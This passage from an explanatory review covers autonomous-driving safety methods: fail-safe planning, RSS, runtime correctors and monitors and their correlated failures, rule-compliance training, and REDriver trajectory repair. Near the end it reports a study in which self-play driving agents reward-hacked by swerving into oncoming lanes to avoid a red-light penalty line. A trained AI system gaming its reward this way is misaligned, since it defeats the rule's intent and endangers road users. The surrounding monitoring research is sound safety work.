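RSS limits what the car may do next. Another way to get a guarantee is to make sure that the car always has a finished escape plan. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a 2020 paper by Pek and colleagues, describes a safety layer of this kind, which can be added to an existing planner. It aims at "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users do anything the traffic rules allow. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification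 of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, set out the method in detail:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on what other road users will probably do.
2. The verification software computes every place that each of them could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the intended trajectory from which the car can still avoid all those places.
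4. From that point, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory* to a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If these steps succeed, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to that point. If they fail, the car keeps to its previous verified plan, including the escape at the end of it.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each planning cycle, it either gets a new plan with a verified escape or keeps the old plan, which remains valid because it already allowed for everything other road users might legally do.

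The car can escape by swerving as well as by stopping. With the speeds, braking and one-second delay used above, Pek and Althoff's formula for stopping gives a gap of 45 metres, which is shorter than the RSS gap because the formula assumes the car does not accelerate while it reacts. If the next lane is free and the car can move 3.5 metres sideways at 4 m/s², their formula for swerving gives a gap of about 22 metres.

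The argument does not depend on how good the planner is, so training adds nothing to this guarantee while its assumptions hold. Pek and Althoff tested their method on a BMW 7-series, and in some tests they replaced the planner with random steering and acceleration commands. Training does affect how often the car has to fall back on an escape, and a car that kept doing so would be safe but make little progress.

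### What each proof takes for granted

| Method | What the proof promises | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, switching within the recoverable set | The car never enters an unsafe state | The model of the car and its surroundings is accurate, and the safety controller works |
| RSS, following in a lane | The car never hits the car in front | The front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed, the rear car responds in time and can brake as hard as assumed, and the measured speeds and distances are right |
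| Fail-safe trajectories | The car never causes a collision | Sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, others drive legally, and the car follows its plan within a known margin |

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own method assumes that others obey the law. This assumption is weaker because it allows for every legal manoeuvre, but a driver who runs a red light still violates it. They do adjust the prediction when a particular road user misbehaves. They also point out that after a crash, the manufacturer could show that someone else had broken the rules, which would help in court but would not have prevented the crash.

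A correct proof can also cover too weak a property. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrector for cruise control that keeps a car more than 10 metres behind the one in front. The corrector can block or delay a command, or insert one of its own between two regular checks. In the paper's example, the controller sends a command to accelerate when the gap is 79 metres and closing. The corrector blocks it and makes the car slow down 1.7 seconds later, so the gap stays above 10 metres.

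The example assumes that the front car holds a constant 50 kilometres an hour. If both cars are travelling at that speed, 11 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 metres. The rear car, which in the example can brake at no more than 3 m/s², needs 32 metres and crashes, even though it kept its distance perfectly until then. Sarwar and colleagues warn that systems proved correct can fail when conditions depart from the assumptions, which is one of their reasons for adding a corrector, although the corrector also relies on assumptions.

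### The arithmetic of two layers

A car that uses both methods breaks a rule in one of two ways. Either the network proposes a violation and the corrector fails to stop it, or the network proposes something lawful and the corrector turns it into a violation. So

V = B × m + H

where V is the number of violations in, say, 10,000 encounters, B is the number of times the network proposes a violation, *m* is the share of those that the corrector misses or fails to prevent, and H is the number of violations that the corrector causes. Training for compliance is meant to reduce B, and a good corrector has a low *m* and a low H.

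If *m* and H stay the same, using both training and the corrector leaves fewer violations than using the corrector alone. Suppose B is 100, *m* is 14 percent and H is 1. The corrector alone prevents 86 violations, and 15 remain, counting H. If training first cuts B to 20, the corrector prevents about 17, and about 4 remain.

But *m* is an average over different kinds of error, and training can change the mix. Suppose the corrector misses 5 percent of easy errors, such as ignoring a large red light straight ahead, and 50 percent of hard ones, such as ignoring a light in low sun. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

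| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total (B) | Prevented | Missed | Miss rate (m) | Violations (V), with H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 86 | 14 | 14% | 15 |
| Training removes mostly easy errors | 4 | 16 | 20 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 41% | 9.2 |
| Training removes easy errors but adds hard ones | 4 | 30 | 34 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 45% | 16.2 |

In the middle row, the car is safer even though the miss rate has almost tripled, because training removed errors and added none. A rising miss rate is therefore not a problem in itself, but it makes the benefit smaller than the fall in B suggests. The network makes 80 percent fewer errors, but violations fall by only 39 percent.

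In the bottom row, the network alone is much better than before, but the car as a whole is slightly worse. This can happen only if training creates new errors that the corrector tends to miss. Interventions that prevent a violation fall in both cases, so a low intervention count does not show that the car breaks fewer rules.

### Violations that the corrector causes

Correctors also intervene when the network's proposal is lawful. If they do so in 0.5 percent of such encounters, they add about 50 unnecessary interventions per 10,000 encounters, however well the network drives. As the network improves, these make up a larger share of all interventions. In the example above, 86 of about 136 interventions prevent a violation before training, compared with about 12 of 62 in the middle row.

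Some of those do harm. A car that brakes hard for a red light that isn't there may be hit from behind, or stop where stopping is illegal. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes separate measures for the safety a monitor adds, the danger that remains, and the availability the system loses. The measure of added safety is negative when H in the formula is larger than the number of violations prevented, which becomes more likely as B approaches zero.

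*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a harmful intervention on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had written a rule that made sense in normal flight, and a monitor is most likely to act in an emergency.

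### When both layers fail together

Testing the corrector by itself usually gives the wrong value for *m*. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others for any system, so if one system has just failed, the situation is probably a hard one and the other system is more likely to fail too. If the network and the corrector each fail at one red light in a thousand, the rate at which both fail is therefore usually higher than the one in a million that multiplying the two rates would give.

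Suppose that one red light in a hundred is hard to see because of low sun. The network and the corrector each fail at 10 percent of these lights and never at any others. Each still fails at one light in a thousand overall. But they fail together at one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as the multiplication predicts. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are each system's chance of failure in a given situation. The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. In this example it makes up 99 percent of the result, and it is very hard to estimate for a real system.

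The value of *m* therefore depends on which network the corrector supervises. A camera-based corrector is especially likely to miss what the network misses, because fog, glare and dirt affect both. A network trained to comply would probably fail mainly when it cannot detect the traffic light, and the corrector often cannot detect it then either.

The same problem affects how RSS handles sensing errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, so they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. They get this estimate by multiplying the systems' failure rates, so they would need more data if heavy rain degrades both systems.

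### A corrector that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication does work. Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly call it free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Instead of asking how often the backup fails, they ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. The chance that both systems fail when needed is then at most

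P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

This avoids the covariance because whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one situation to the next. Learning that the backup has a fault somewhere does not make the main system more likely to fail in a given situation. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

Littlewood and Rushby then add a term for mistakes common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what they are supposed to do. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, the backup has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, and the chance of a common mistake is 1 in 100,000, the total chance of failure is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from the common mistake, and improving either system would not reduce that half. In a car that uses one list of properties for both training and correction,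 a wrong property is a mistake common to both.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", but the argument still applies to only part of a driving corrector. The code that compares an acceleration command with −0.25 is short enough to be perfect, but the camera system that detects whether the light is red is not perfect, because its accuracy varies from scene to scene. Littlewood and Rushby say of monitors in general that how well a monitored property matches the real event is a matter of reliability, not perfection. A proof of the corrector's code therefore leaves most of *m* unknown.

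### Training that made a monitor less useful

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether training can make a monitored car less safe. They trained a network to drive by trial and error in the CARLA simulator, saved it at five stages, and tested each version in 2,400 trips. A separate safety monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and could trigger emergency braking.

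The simulation first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. It then repeated the trip with the monitor on, and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This showed which crashes the monitor could prevent. It also meant that the monitor could not cause any crashes, so H was zero by design.

| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km, no monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
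|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

From stage 1 to stage 5, training made the car safer with or without the monitor. From stage 2 to stage 5, however, the crash rate in heavier traffic fell 26 percent for the network alone but rose 18 percent for the car with its monitor. Multiplying out the figures shows that the monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and let 0.17 through, while at stage 5 it prevented 0.31 and let 0.20 through. The later training had removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and added a few that it could not prevent. This matches the bottom row of the invented example.

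Assuming that the monitor works as well at stage 5 as it did at stage 2 would underestimate the crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over the four traffic settings. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. This makes a corrector much less appealing as a fixed safeguard for a network that keeps learning.

The experiment shows that the effect is possible, and Terrosi and colleagues claim no more than that. The car drove very badly, crashing about once every 3.4 kilometres even at its best. There was only one training run, and the difference in normal traffic, 0.120 against 0.125, could easily be chance. The researchers counted only crashes, not broken traffic rules, and the monitor checked only for obstacles.

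The result is consistent with Toledo and colleagues' statement that building compliance into training reduces the need for corrections. As they would predict, the monitor had fewer crashes to prevent at stage 5. But the result undermines the inference that fewer corrections mean a safer car. Judging safety requires measuring B, *m* and H separately.

### Making the layers fail differently

The covariance is smaller when the two layers depend on different things. Terrosi and colleagues gave the monitor a laser scanner and the network other sensors, as is standard practice, but the monitor still became less effective. Different sensors help only if the remaining errors come from sensing. A laser scanner detects a pedestrian in the dark, but it cannot make a car stop in time for one who steps out two metres ahead.

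Layers that look for different problems can do better. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests three kinds of monitor on a system that helps aircraft land using camera images. The monitors check whether conditions are within the system's design limits, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network is likely to be wrong about it. The safety gain from combining them was nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly caught different errors. But each added monitor also led the system to reject more images, which made it available less often. An aircraft can often climb away and try again after a rejected image, but a car in traffic has to act immediately.

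In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), engineers describe pressure in the opposite direction. Safety standards are poorly suited to machine learning, so companies often certify a conventional monitor and base the whole safety case on it. One engineer objected to moving safety out of the model, saying, "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety." The formula supports this objection when the corrector's assumptions fail, for instance when its camera misses a red light. In that case *m* is 100 percent, and whether the car stops depends entirely on what the network learned.

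## Simulation experiments on training for compliance

Researchers test how much training can teach a network about traffic rules by training one network with the rules and one without, then counting each network's violations. Toledo and colleagues made this comparison for T4PC, first on a small network they built for the test and then on two complete driving systems. They trained with scene graphs built from the simulator's ground truth, so perception errors never affected the rule checks.

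### How T4PC works

T4PC starts with recorded drives, a list of properties and a network, which can be new or already trained. It has five steps:

1. Software builds a scene graph for every recorded frame and checks each property. A property is *active* in a frame if its precondition holds there.
2. The software counts the frames in which each property is active. If they make up too small a share of the data, the developer adds altered copies of existing frames.
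3. The software checks that properties active in the same frame do not contradict each other.
4. During training, the software *masks* (switches off) the ordinary loss on every frame where the recorded command breaks an active property.
5. The software adds a property loss wherever the network's own command breaks an active property. It multiplies this loss by a weight, which grows for as long as the violations continue.

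Suppose a frame shows a red light for the car's lane, but the recorded driver accelerated with a command of 0.5. The network's command is 0.4. The ordinary loss would pull the network towards 0.5, so T4PC masks it. The property allows commands up to −0.25, so the property loss is 0.4 − (−0.25) = 0.65.

This way of turning a limit into a loss is older than T4PC. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) gives the version used in DL2, a method for training networks with logical formulas. In DL2, the statement "t is at most t′" becomes the loss max(0, t − t′). T4PC adds the scene graph, which lets it apply the loss only in frames where the light is red.

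The total loss for a frame is

L = L_main + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λₙLₙ

where L_main is the ordinary loss after masking, L₁ to Lₙ are the property losses, and each λ is the weight of one property. All the weights start at zero. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the software updates them:

new λᵢ = old λᵢ + ρᵢ × (sum of Lᵢ over the epoch)

The step size ρ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. In the first epoch, the red-light frame has no effect because its ordinary loss is masked and the weight of its property loss is zero. If the red-light losses in that epoch add up to 20, the weight rises to 2, so the frame then contributes 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 to the total. If the losses in the second epoch add up to 5, the weight rises to 2.5. A property loss is never negative, so the weight never falls. The weight of a rule keeps growing as long as the network keeps breaking it, so the developer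 does not have to guess the weights in advance.

The technique is called Lagrangian dual optimisation. For some simple mathematical problems, it provably finds the best solution that satisfies every constraint, but this proof does not cover training a neural network. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) reports that the closely related augmented Lagrangian method has no such guarantee for deep networks. In its experiments, networks trained with that method violated their constraints even on test data that resembled the training data. Those networks predicted how vehicles and other machines move and did not make driving decisions, but the mathematical difficulty is the same.

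### Six rules in six towns

For the main experiment, Toledo and colleagues recorded 400,487 frames in six CARLA towns, each with a front-camera image, the steering and acceleration commands, and a scene graph. Their network produced steering and acceleration commands from a single image. They trained it for 15 epochs on five towns and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until they had tested on every town. For comparison, they trained the same network without properties.

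The network produced a command for each recorded frame, and software checked the command against the properties. The experiment did not involve driving a car. The table shows the total number of violations across the six test towns.

| Property | Training frames where it is active (average) | Violations without T4PC | Trained on this property alone | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if anything is within 10 m ahead in the lane | 75,166 | 522 | 192 | 423 |
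| Brake for a red or yellow light | 121,021 | 4,198 | 854 | 1,118 |
| Accelerate if the lane is clear for 25 m and no light or sign requires a stop | 57,404 | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,781 |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane is clear for 10 m | 23,252 | 588 | 190 | 471 |
| Do not steer right out of the rightmost lane | 210,338 | 5,912 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not steer left out of the leftmost lane | 195,804 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

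When the network trained on one property at a time, violations of the first four properties fell by 34 to 80 percent. When it trained on all six, total violations fell by 72 percent, from 13,513 to 3,793.

More than half of that reduction comes from the rule against steering right. Excluding that rule, total violations fall by almost exactly half, from 7,601 to 3,793. The steering rule is also a weak test of good driving. It limits steering to the right to about 5 degrees whenever the car is in the rightmost lane and outside a junction, with no exception for bends. A network can satisfy it by never steering further right than that, even when a tight bend requires it. Some of the original 5,912 violations of this rule may have been ordinary cornering.

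Toledo and colleagues point out that no property was violated more often overall, even when the network was trained on all six. But their town-by-town figures show five increases. In Town 7, the network trained on all six properties failed to brake for something close ahead 227 times, compared with 133 times for the network trained without properties. When a network was trained on the braking property alone, violations of it fell in every town. The likely cause of the Town 7 increase is competition between properties, since two of the six require the network to accelerate. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the increases may be chance. Still, they are a reason to doubt that training for compliance is "always beneficial", because a network can break fewer rules in total while breaking a dangerous one more often.

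### Why some rules are harder to learn

During training, the scene graph is used to determine whether a rule applies. The trained network receives only the camera image, so it can obey a rule only if it can recognise from that image that the rule applies.

With a single camera, the colour of a traffic light is easy to recognise, but distance is much harder to judge. Training on the green-light property alone removed 68 percent of its violations, even though it was active in the fewest frames, about 23,000. The rule about accelerating when the lane is clear for 25 metres was active in more than twice as many frames, but training on it removed only 34 percent of its violations. Of the 1,511 that remained, 1,257 were in Town 10, where parked cars line the streets. Toledo and colleagues think the network mistook these for cars in its own lane.

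A network that cannot detect when a rule applies can still reduce its loss by changing its behaviour everywhere. This seems to have happened with the 25-metre rule. Training on it made the network's acceleration commands noticeably less accurate, and Toledo and colleagues suggest that the network had become more likely to accelerate in general. That reduces violations of a rule about moving off, but it is undesirable when the car is approaching a queue.

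The amount of data may also matter. The two rules with the largest improvements, on steering right and on red lights, were active in about 210,000 and 121,000 frames. Both are also easy to recognise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of easier recognition.

### Longer training

To see whether more training would remove the remaining violations, Toledo and colleagues trained three networks on all six properties for 72 hours each, or 156 epochs. They counted violations on separate frames from the same towns. The average count was 10,099 at the start, 742 after 15 epochs and 364 after 63 epochs. It never went lower in the remaining 93 epochs.

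The first 15 epochs took about 5 hours and the first 63 about 21 hours, so the last part of the improvement took about 16 hours. Adding rules beyond the first took little extra time. Processing one batch of images took 232 milliseconds with no rules, 612 with one and 618 with six.

The fall from 10,099 to 742 violations is larger than the 72 percent reduction in the main experiment, but it starts from a network that had barely learned to drive, so the remaining violations make a fairer comparison. After 15 epochs, the networks committed about 1.6 violations per 100 frames in familiar towns, compared with about 6.9 in unfamiliar towns in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the long run used only one selection of towns, but it suggests that much of what the network learned did not carry over to new streets.

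Most developers already have a trained network and would prefer to improve it without starting again, so Toledo and colleagues trained their ordinary networks for 15 more epochs with one property at a time. Violations fell by 35 to 77 percent for the four acceleration rules and by 98 percent for steering right, much as they had when training from scratch. But the damage to ordinary driving was larger. With the green-light rule, the error in the acceleration commands grew by 15 percent, whereas training from scratch on the same rule had slightly reduced it. A trained network's weights already imitate the recorded driver well, and the new loss moves the network away from them.

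### TCP and its stop signs

Toledo and colleagues also applied T4PC to TCP and InterFuser, two of the best systems on CARLA's public leaderboard, and let them drive in the simulator. They did this because counting bad commands on recorded frames does not show how a car will drive, since one bad command may do no harm and a series of slightly weak ones may cause a crash.

TCP drives using one camera image, the car's speed and the next point on its route. It often failed to stop at stop signs, so Toledo and colleagues trained it on the two stop-sign properties described earlier, one for braking and one for setting off again.

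The recordings contained very few useful examples. The braking property was active in 913 of 206,268 frames, or 0.44 percent, and the accelerating property in 481. Toledo and colleagues aimed for shares of 10 and 5 percent, so they copied each of about 1,400 stop-sign frames many times with different car speeds. This produced 26,505 examples for the braking property and 13,860 for the accelerating property, but added no new images of stop signs.

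They then gave TCP extra training, equal to 10, 15 or 20 percent of its original training, with and without T4PC. Both versions used the same recordings. For each combination, they trained five networks and drove each one five times on ten routes.

| Extra training | Stop-sign infractions, without → with T4PC | Blocked vehicle, without → with | Driving score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 → 0.54 | 0.00 → 0.09 | 79.2 → 81.1 |
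| 15% | 1.02 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 78.4 → 82.0 |
| 20% | 1.06 → 0.76 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 76.0 → 81.8 |

Stop-sign infractions fell by 38 percent on average. After the shortest training, the car also got stuck significantly more often, as one would expect if it had learned to stop at the sign but not to set off again. With longer training, it got stuck less often, but stop-sign infractions fell by less.

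With T4PC, the driving score stayed close to 82 however long the training lasted. The gap between the versions with and without T4PC widened mainly because the score without it fell from 79.2 to 76.0. Extra training on these recordings apparently harmed TCP. T4PC prevented that harm, which is useful but different from improving the original system.

Toledo and colleagues tested significance on 25 results for each version, but these came from five networks that each drove five times, and repeated drives by one network are not independent evidence about the training method. They also compared ten measures at three training lengths for each system, so one or two of the smaller side effects could be due to chance. The drop in stop-sign infractions is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

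### InterFuser and its hand-written controller

InterFuser uses three cameras and a laser scanner. Its network outputs ten future positions, a map of nearby objects, and information about traffic lights, stop signs and junctions. More than 400 lines of Python code then turn these into steering and acceleration.

T4PC's loss cannot be backpropagated through this code, because slightly raising the estimated probability of a red light usually has no effect, but the car suddenly brakes if the estimate crosses a threshold.

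Toledo and colleagues got around this by recording the controller's inputs and the acceleration it produced, then training a second network to imitate it. On a scale from −1 to 0.75, the second network's output was off by 0.04 on average. The loss could then pass back through the second network into InterFuser's network. They needed the second network only for training, and they copied only the acceleration part of the controller because none of the chosen properties concerned steering. They warn that more complex controllers are harder to copy, especially those with a memory.

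InterFuser was trained on the four acceleration properties from the table of six rules. Red-light infractions hardly changed after the shortest training. After the two longer ones, they fell from 0.43 to 0.24 and from 0.42 to 0.19, a 55 percent reduction in the second case. The longest training also reduced collisions with pedestrians from 0.28 to 0.17.

But after the longest training, timeouts on the car's routes rose from 0.14 to 0.23. Toledo and colleagues offer two explanations. The rule about accelerating on a clear road does not cover junctions, where several lanes overlap, so it could not help a car that hesitated there. The imitated controller may also have misled the training. Collisions with other vehicles were higher with T4PC at all three training lengths (0.62 against 0.52 at the longest), even though one of the rules was to brake for anything close ahead. Those differences are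 small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that the braking rule worked.

### Rules as rewards

*Reinforcement learning* does not require a controller for the network to imitate. The network tries actions, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The program can be any code that returns a number, because training does not have to backpropagate the loss through it.

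In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used this method with three rules from the UK Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their driving system is a language model that also takes in camera images and outputs driving commands. It first learned to imitate a driving program in CARLA.

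In the second stage, the model proposes four slightly different commands for each scene. Software predicts where each command would take the car over a short time and checks the rules that apply. The command scores +1 for each rule the car would satisfy and −1 for each rule it would break. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of rules satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded command.

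Suppose two rules apply, two of the commands satisfy both, and the other two break one each. Leaving out the penalty, the first two commands score 1.05 each and the other two 0.025 each, so the average is about 0.54. In the most successful version of the method, training makes commands that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average.

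The model passed 97.6 percent of rule checks on about 3,600 test images, up from 92.9 percent. On a scale from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied), the score for giving way rose from −1 to +1, for speed from 0.92 to 1, and for following distance only from 0.75 to 0.80. Dagda and colleagues explain that the right distance constantly changes as the car ahead moves, whereas giving way is a single decision to slow down. Toledo and colleagues, who used a different network and training method, also found distance rules hard to teach.

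Imitation alone is not enough, because a model also copies bad driving. The driving program that the model imitated had often driven too fast on icy roads, so the model complied with the speed rule there only 43.6 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model always complied. T4PC masks bad examples so that its model does not learn from them.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The model never drove a route, and the same rule-checking program supplied both the reward and the final score, so the results would not reveal a mistake in that program. A car can also satisfy all three rules by slowing down, and the reward includes nothing for reaching the destination. The best version braked in 38.7 percent of cases while driving straight, compared with about 30 percent for two other versions, and it accelerated in only 4 percent. Because the test used images,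 it could not show whether a car driving this way would reach its destination.

Rewards can also handle rules that span time, which T4PC cannot. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) used robustness as the reward for a set of German motorway rules. Its network learns to estimate how well the car will comply later, and a conventional planner uses the estimate to choose between trajectories. In tests on recorded German motorway traffic, the system could predict and avoid violations that would have occurred after the planned trajectory ended.

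### Compliance at the expense of other driving

Several recent experiments have found, like the one on InterFuser, that a car gives something up when it learns to follow a rule.

In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a driving network by reinforcement learning in nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recordings of real traffic into simulated scenes. The network already received the colour of each traffic light as an input. When the team added a reward for obeying the lights, the share of scenes in which the car ran a red light fell from 3.88 to 2.03 percent, counting only scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. But all six overall driving scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points out of 100.

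The nuPlan score counts progress but not red-light violations, and a car that waits at lights makes less progress. A developer seeking the best score would therefore leave out the red-light reward, and the network Xiaomi presents as its main result does not use it. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for compliance with traffic signs, likewise argues that a system can score well on existing tests and still break basic traffic rules.

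*Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) also uses nuPlan for testing, but adds penalties to the training loss, as T4PC does. The penalties apply to a whole planned trajectory. The collision penalty requires a gap that grows with the speed at which the car is closing on another vehicle, which avoids the weakness of a fixed 10-metre limit. Other penalties cover leaving the lane, speeding, harsh driving and lack of progress.

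On the hardest set of scenes, the collision score (where higher is better) rose from 87.0 to 92.1 and the speed-limit score from 97.4 to 98.3, while progress fell from 92.7 to 90.1. The overall score improved slightly. On another set the collision score also rose, but progress fell enough to lower the overall score from 82.7 to 81.4. Progress fell on all three sets that Ye and colleagues tested, even though they included a penalty meant to prevent this.

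Results on recordings of real roads are more modest. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker Qualcomm, gave rare moments of braking and setting off up to 15 times as much weight in training and required the network to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. It did not penalise violations directly. The share of red-light cases in which the planned path overshot the line fell from 7.3 to 6.8 percent, but unnecessary stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 percent.

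Running a red light is usually the worse mistake, so this trade-off may still be worthwhile. But a network that stops at green lights has partly learned to stop at traffic lights in general, and a corrector with only a red-light property would not change that.

### Satisfying the reward without obeying the rule

A network learns whatever reduces its loss or raises its reward, which may differ from what the rule's author meant. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a clear example of this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained a network by *self-play*, in which it controls many cars in the same simulated traffic and learns from rewards rather than human examples. The streets came from a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system.

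Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane and penalized cars for crossing it. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to run the light without a penalty by swerving around the line into the oncoming lane. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 16 percent were of this type.

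Most of the other 84 percent arose because training and the CARLA test defined red-light violations differently. In training, the network was penalized if the car touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes.

The training included no reward for stop signs, because the map of Tartu does not distinguish them from give-way signs and Sisask and colleagues did not want the car to stop at every give-way sign. The network learned to avoid collisions but not to respect the signs. In 62 percent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, no other vehicle was in the way. In another 24 percent, the car stopped to let someone pass, but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14 percent it created a dangerous situation.

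They then staged 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car at a stop or give-way line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. When they hid the lines from the network, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the red-light loophole with a further penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They have no similar penalty for failing to give way, because they have not found a general way to tell whether a car has yielded at a line. For rules of that kind, they propose adding examples of human driving to the training.

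## Simulation experiments on repairing the planned trajectory

Trained cars still break some traffic rules, and rules such as giving way are hard to teach at all. A corrector has to prevent the remaining violations while the car drives. If the driving system plans a trajectory, the corrector can change it several seconds before the car would break a rule. REDriver (Sun et al., 2024) does this for Baidu's Apollo, and later researchers have compared their own systems with it.

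### How REDriver repairs a plan

REDriver runs between Apollo's planner and its controller. For each new plan, it builds a *trace*, a table of the values of every quantity in the rules at every planned moment. It takes the car's speed and position from the plan, and the colour of the traffic light and the movements of other road users from Apollo's forecasts.

It then computes the robustness of the trace, which is the margin by which a rule holds. If the limit is 90 kilometres an hour and the plan never exceeds 85, the robustness is 5. For longer formulas, the software combines the margins:

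- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

In the earlier red-light example, the Article 38 formula applies only within 2 metres of the stop line, so a car further away satisfies it by a margin equal to its distance from that zone.

| Plan checked up to | Distance to the stop line | Robustness |
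|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 44 m | 42 |
| 2 seconds | 30.66 m | 28.66 |
| 4 seconds | 19.17 m | 17.17 |
| 6 seconds | 8.15 m | 6.15 |
| 8 seconds | −0.75 m | 0 (violation) |

REDriver intervenes before robustness reaches zero, because forecasts can be wrong and a late correction may not work. Its user sets a threshold, which is 10 in this example. Robustness first falls below the threshold at six seconds, when it is 6.15.

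Next, REDriver works out what to change. It calculates a gradient for each quantity, meaning how much the robustness rises when that quantity increases by one unit. The functions "smallest" and "largest" have sharp corners where no gradient exists, so the software replaces them with smooth approximations. For "largest" it uses

max(x₁, …, xₘ) ≈ (1/a) ln(e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ))

with *a* set to 10. At six seconds, the gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line, 0.5 for the distance to the junction, and almost zero for speed. REDriver picks the quantity with the largest gradient among those the car can control, which excludes the colour of the light. It changes that quantity by

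(threshold − robustness) ÷ gradient = (10 − 6.15) ÷ 0.5 = 7.7 metres

The waypoint for six seconds therefore moves back from 35.85 metres to 28.15.

This is twice as far as necessary. In the example, the stop line and the junction are at the same place, so the smooth function splits the gradient equally between them, but moving the car back increases both distances. The robustness rises to 13.85, although moving the car 3.85 metres would have raised it to 10.

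If a step is so large that it lowers the robustness, REDriver halves the step until the robustness rises. Sun and colleagues prove that every repair increases robustness, but not that it brings robustness above zero, so a repaired plan can still break the rule.

In the example, REDriver changes one waypoint and leaves the others alone, so the plan still has the car past the line at eight seconds. The plan also has the car covering 3.3 metres in one two-second interval and 16.6 metres in the next, which no longer matches the planned speeds of about 5 metres per second. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and say that keeping the quantities consistent would amount to rebuilding the planner. In practice, a plan has hundreds of waypoints and Apollo keeps replacing it, so REDriver can adjust the car's course many times.

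Some rules concern commands that a plan does not contain, such as switching on fog lights. A second component checks those commands after the controller issues them.

### Tests at three junctions

Sun and colleagues ran Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL driving simulator at three junctions where Apollo often broke China's traffic-light law. They ran each junction 100 times without REDriver and 100 times with it at each of 13 thresholds between 0 and 1.2, all far below the threshold of 10 in the worked example.

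| | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
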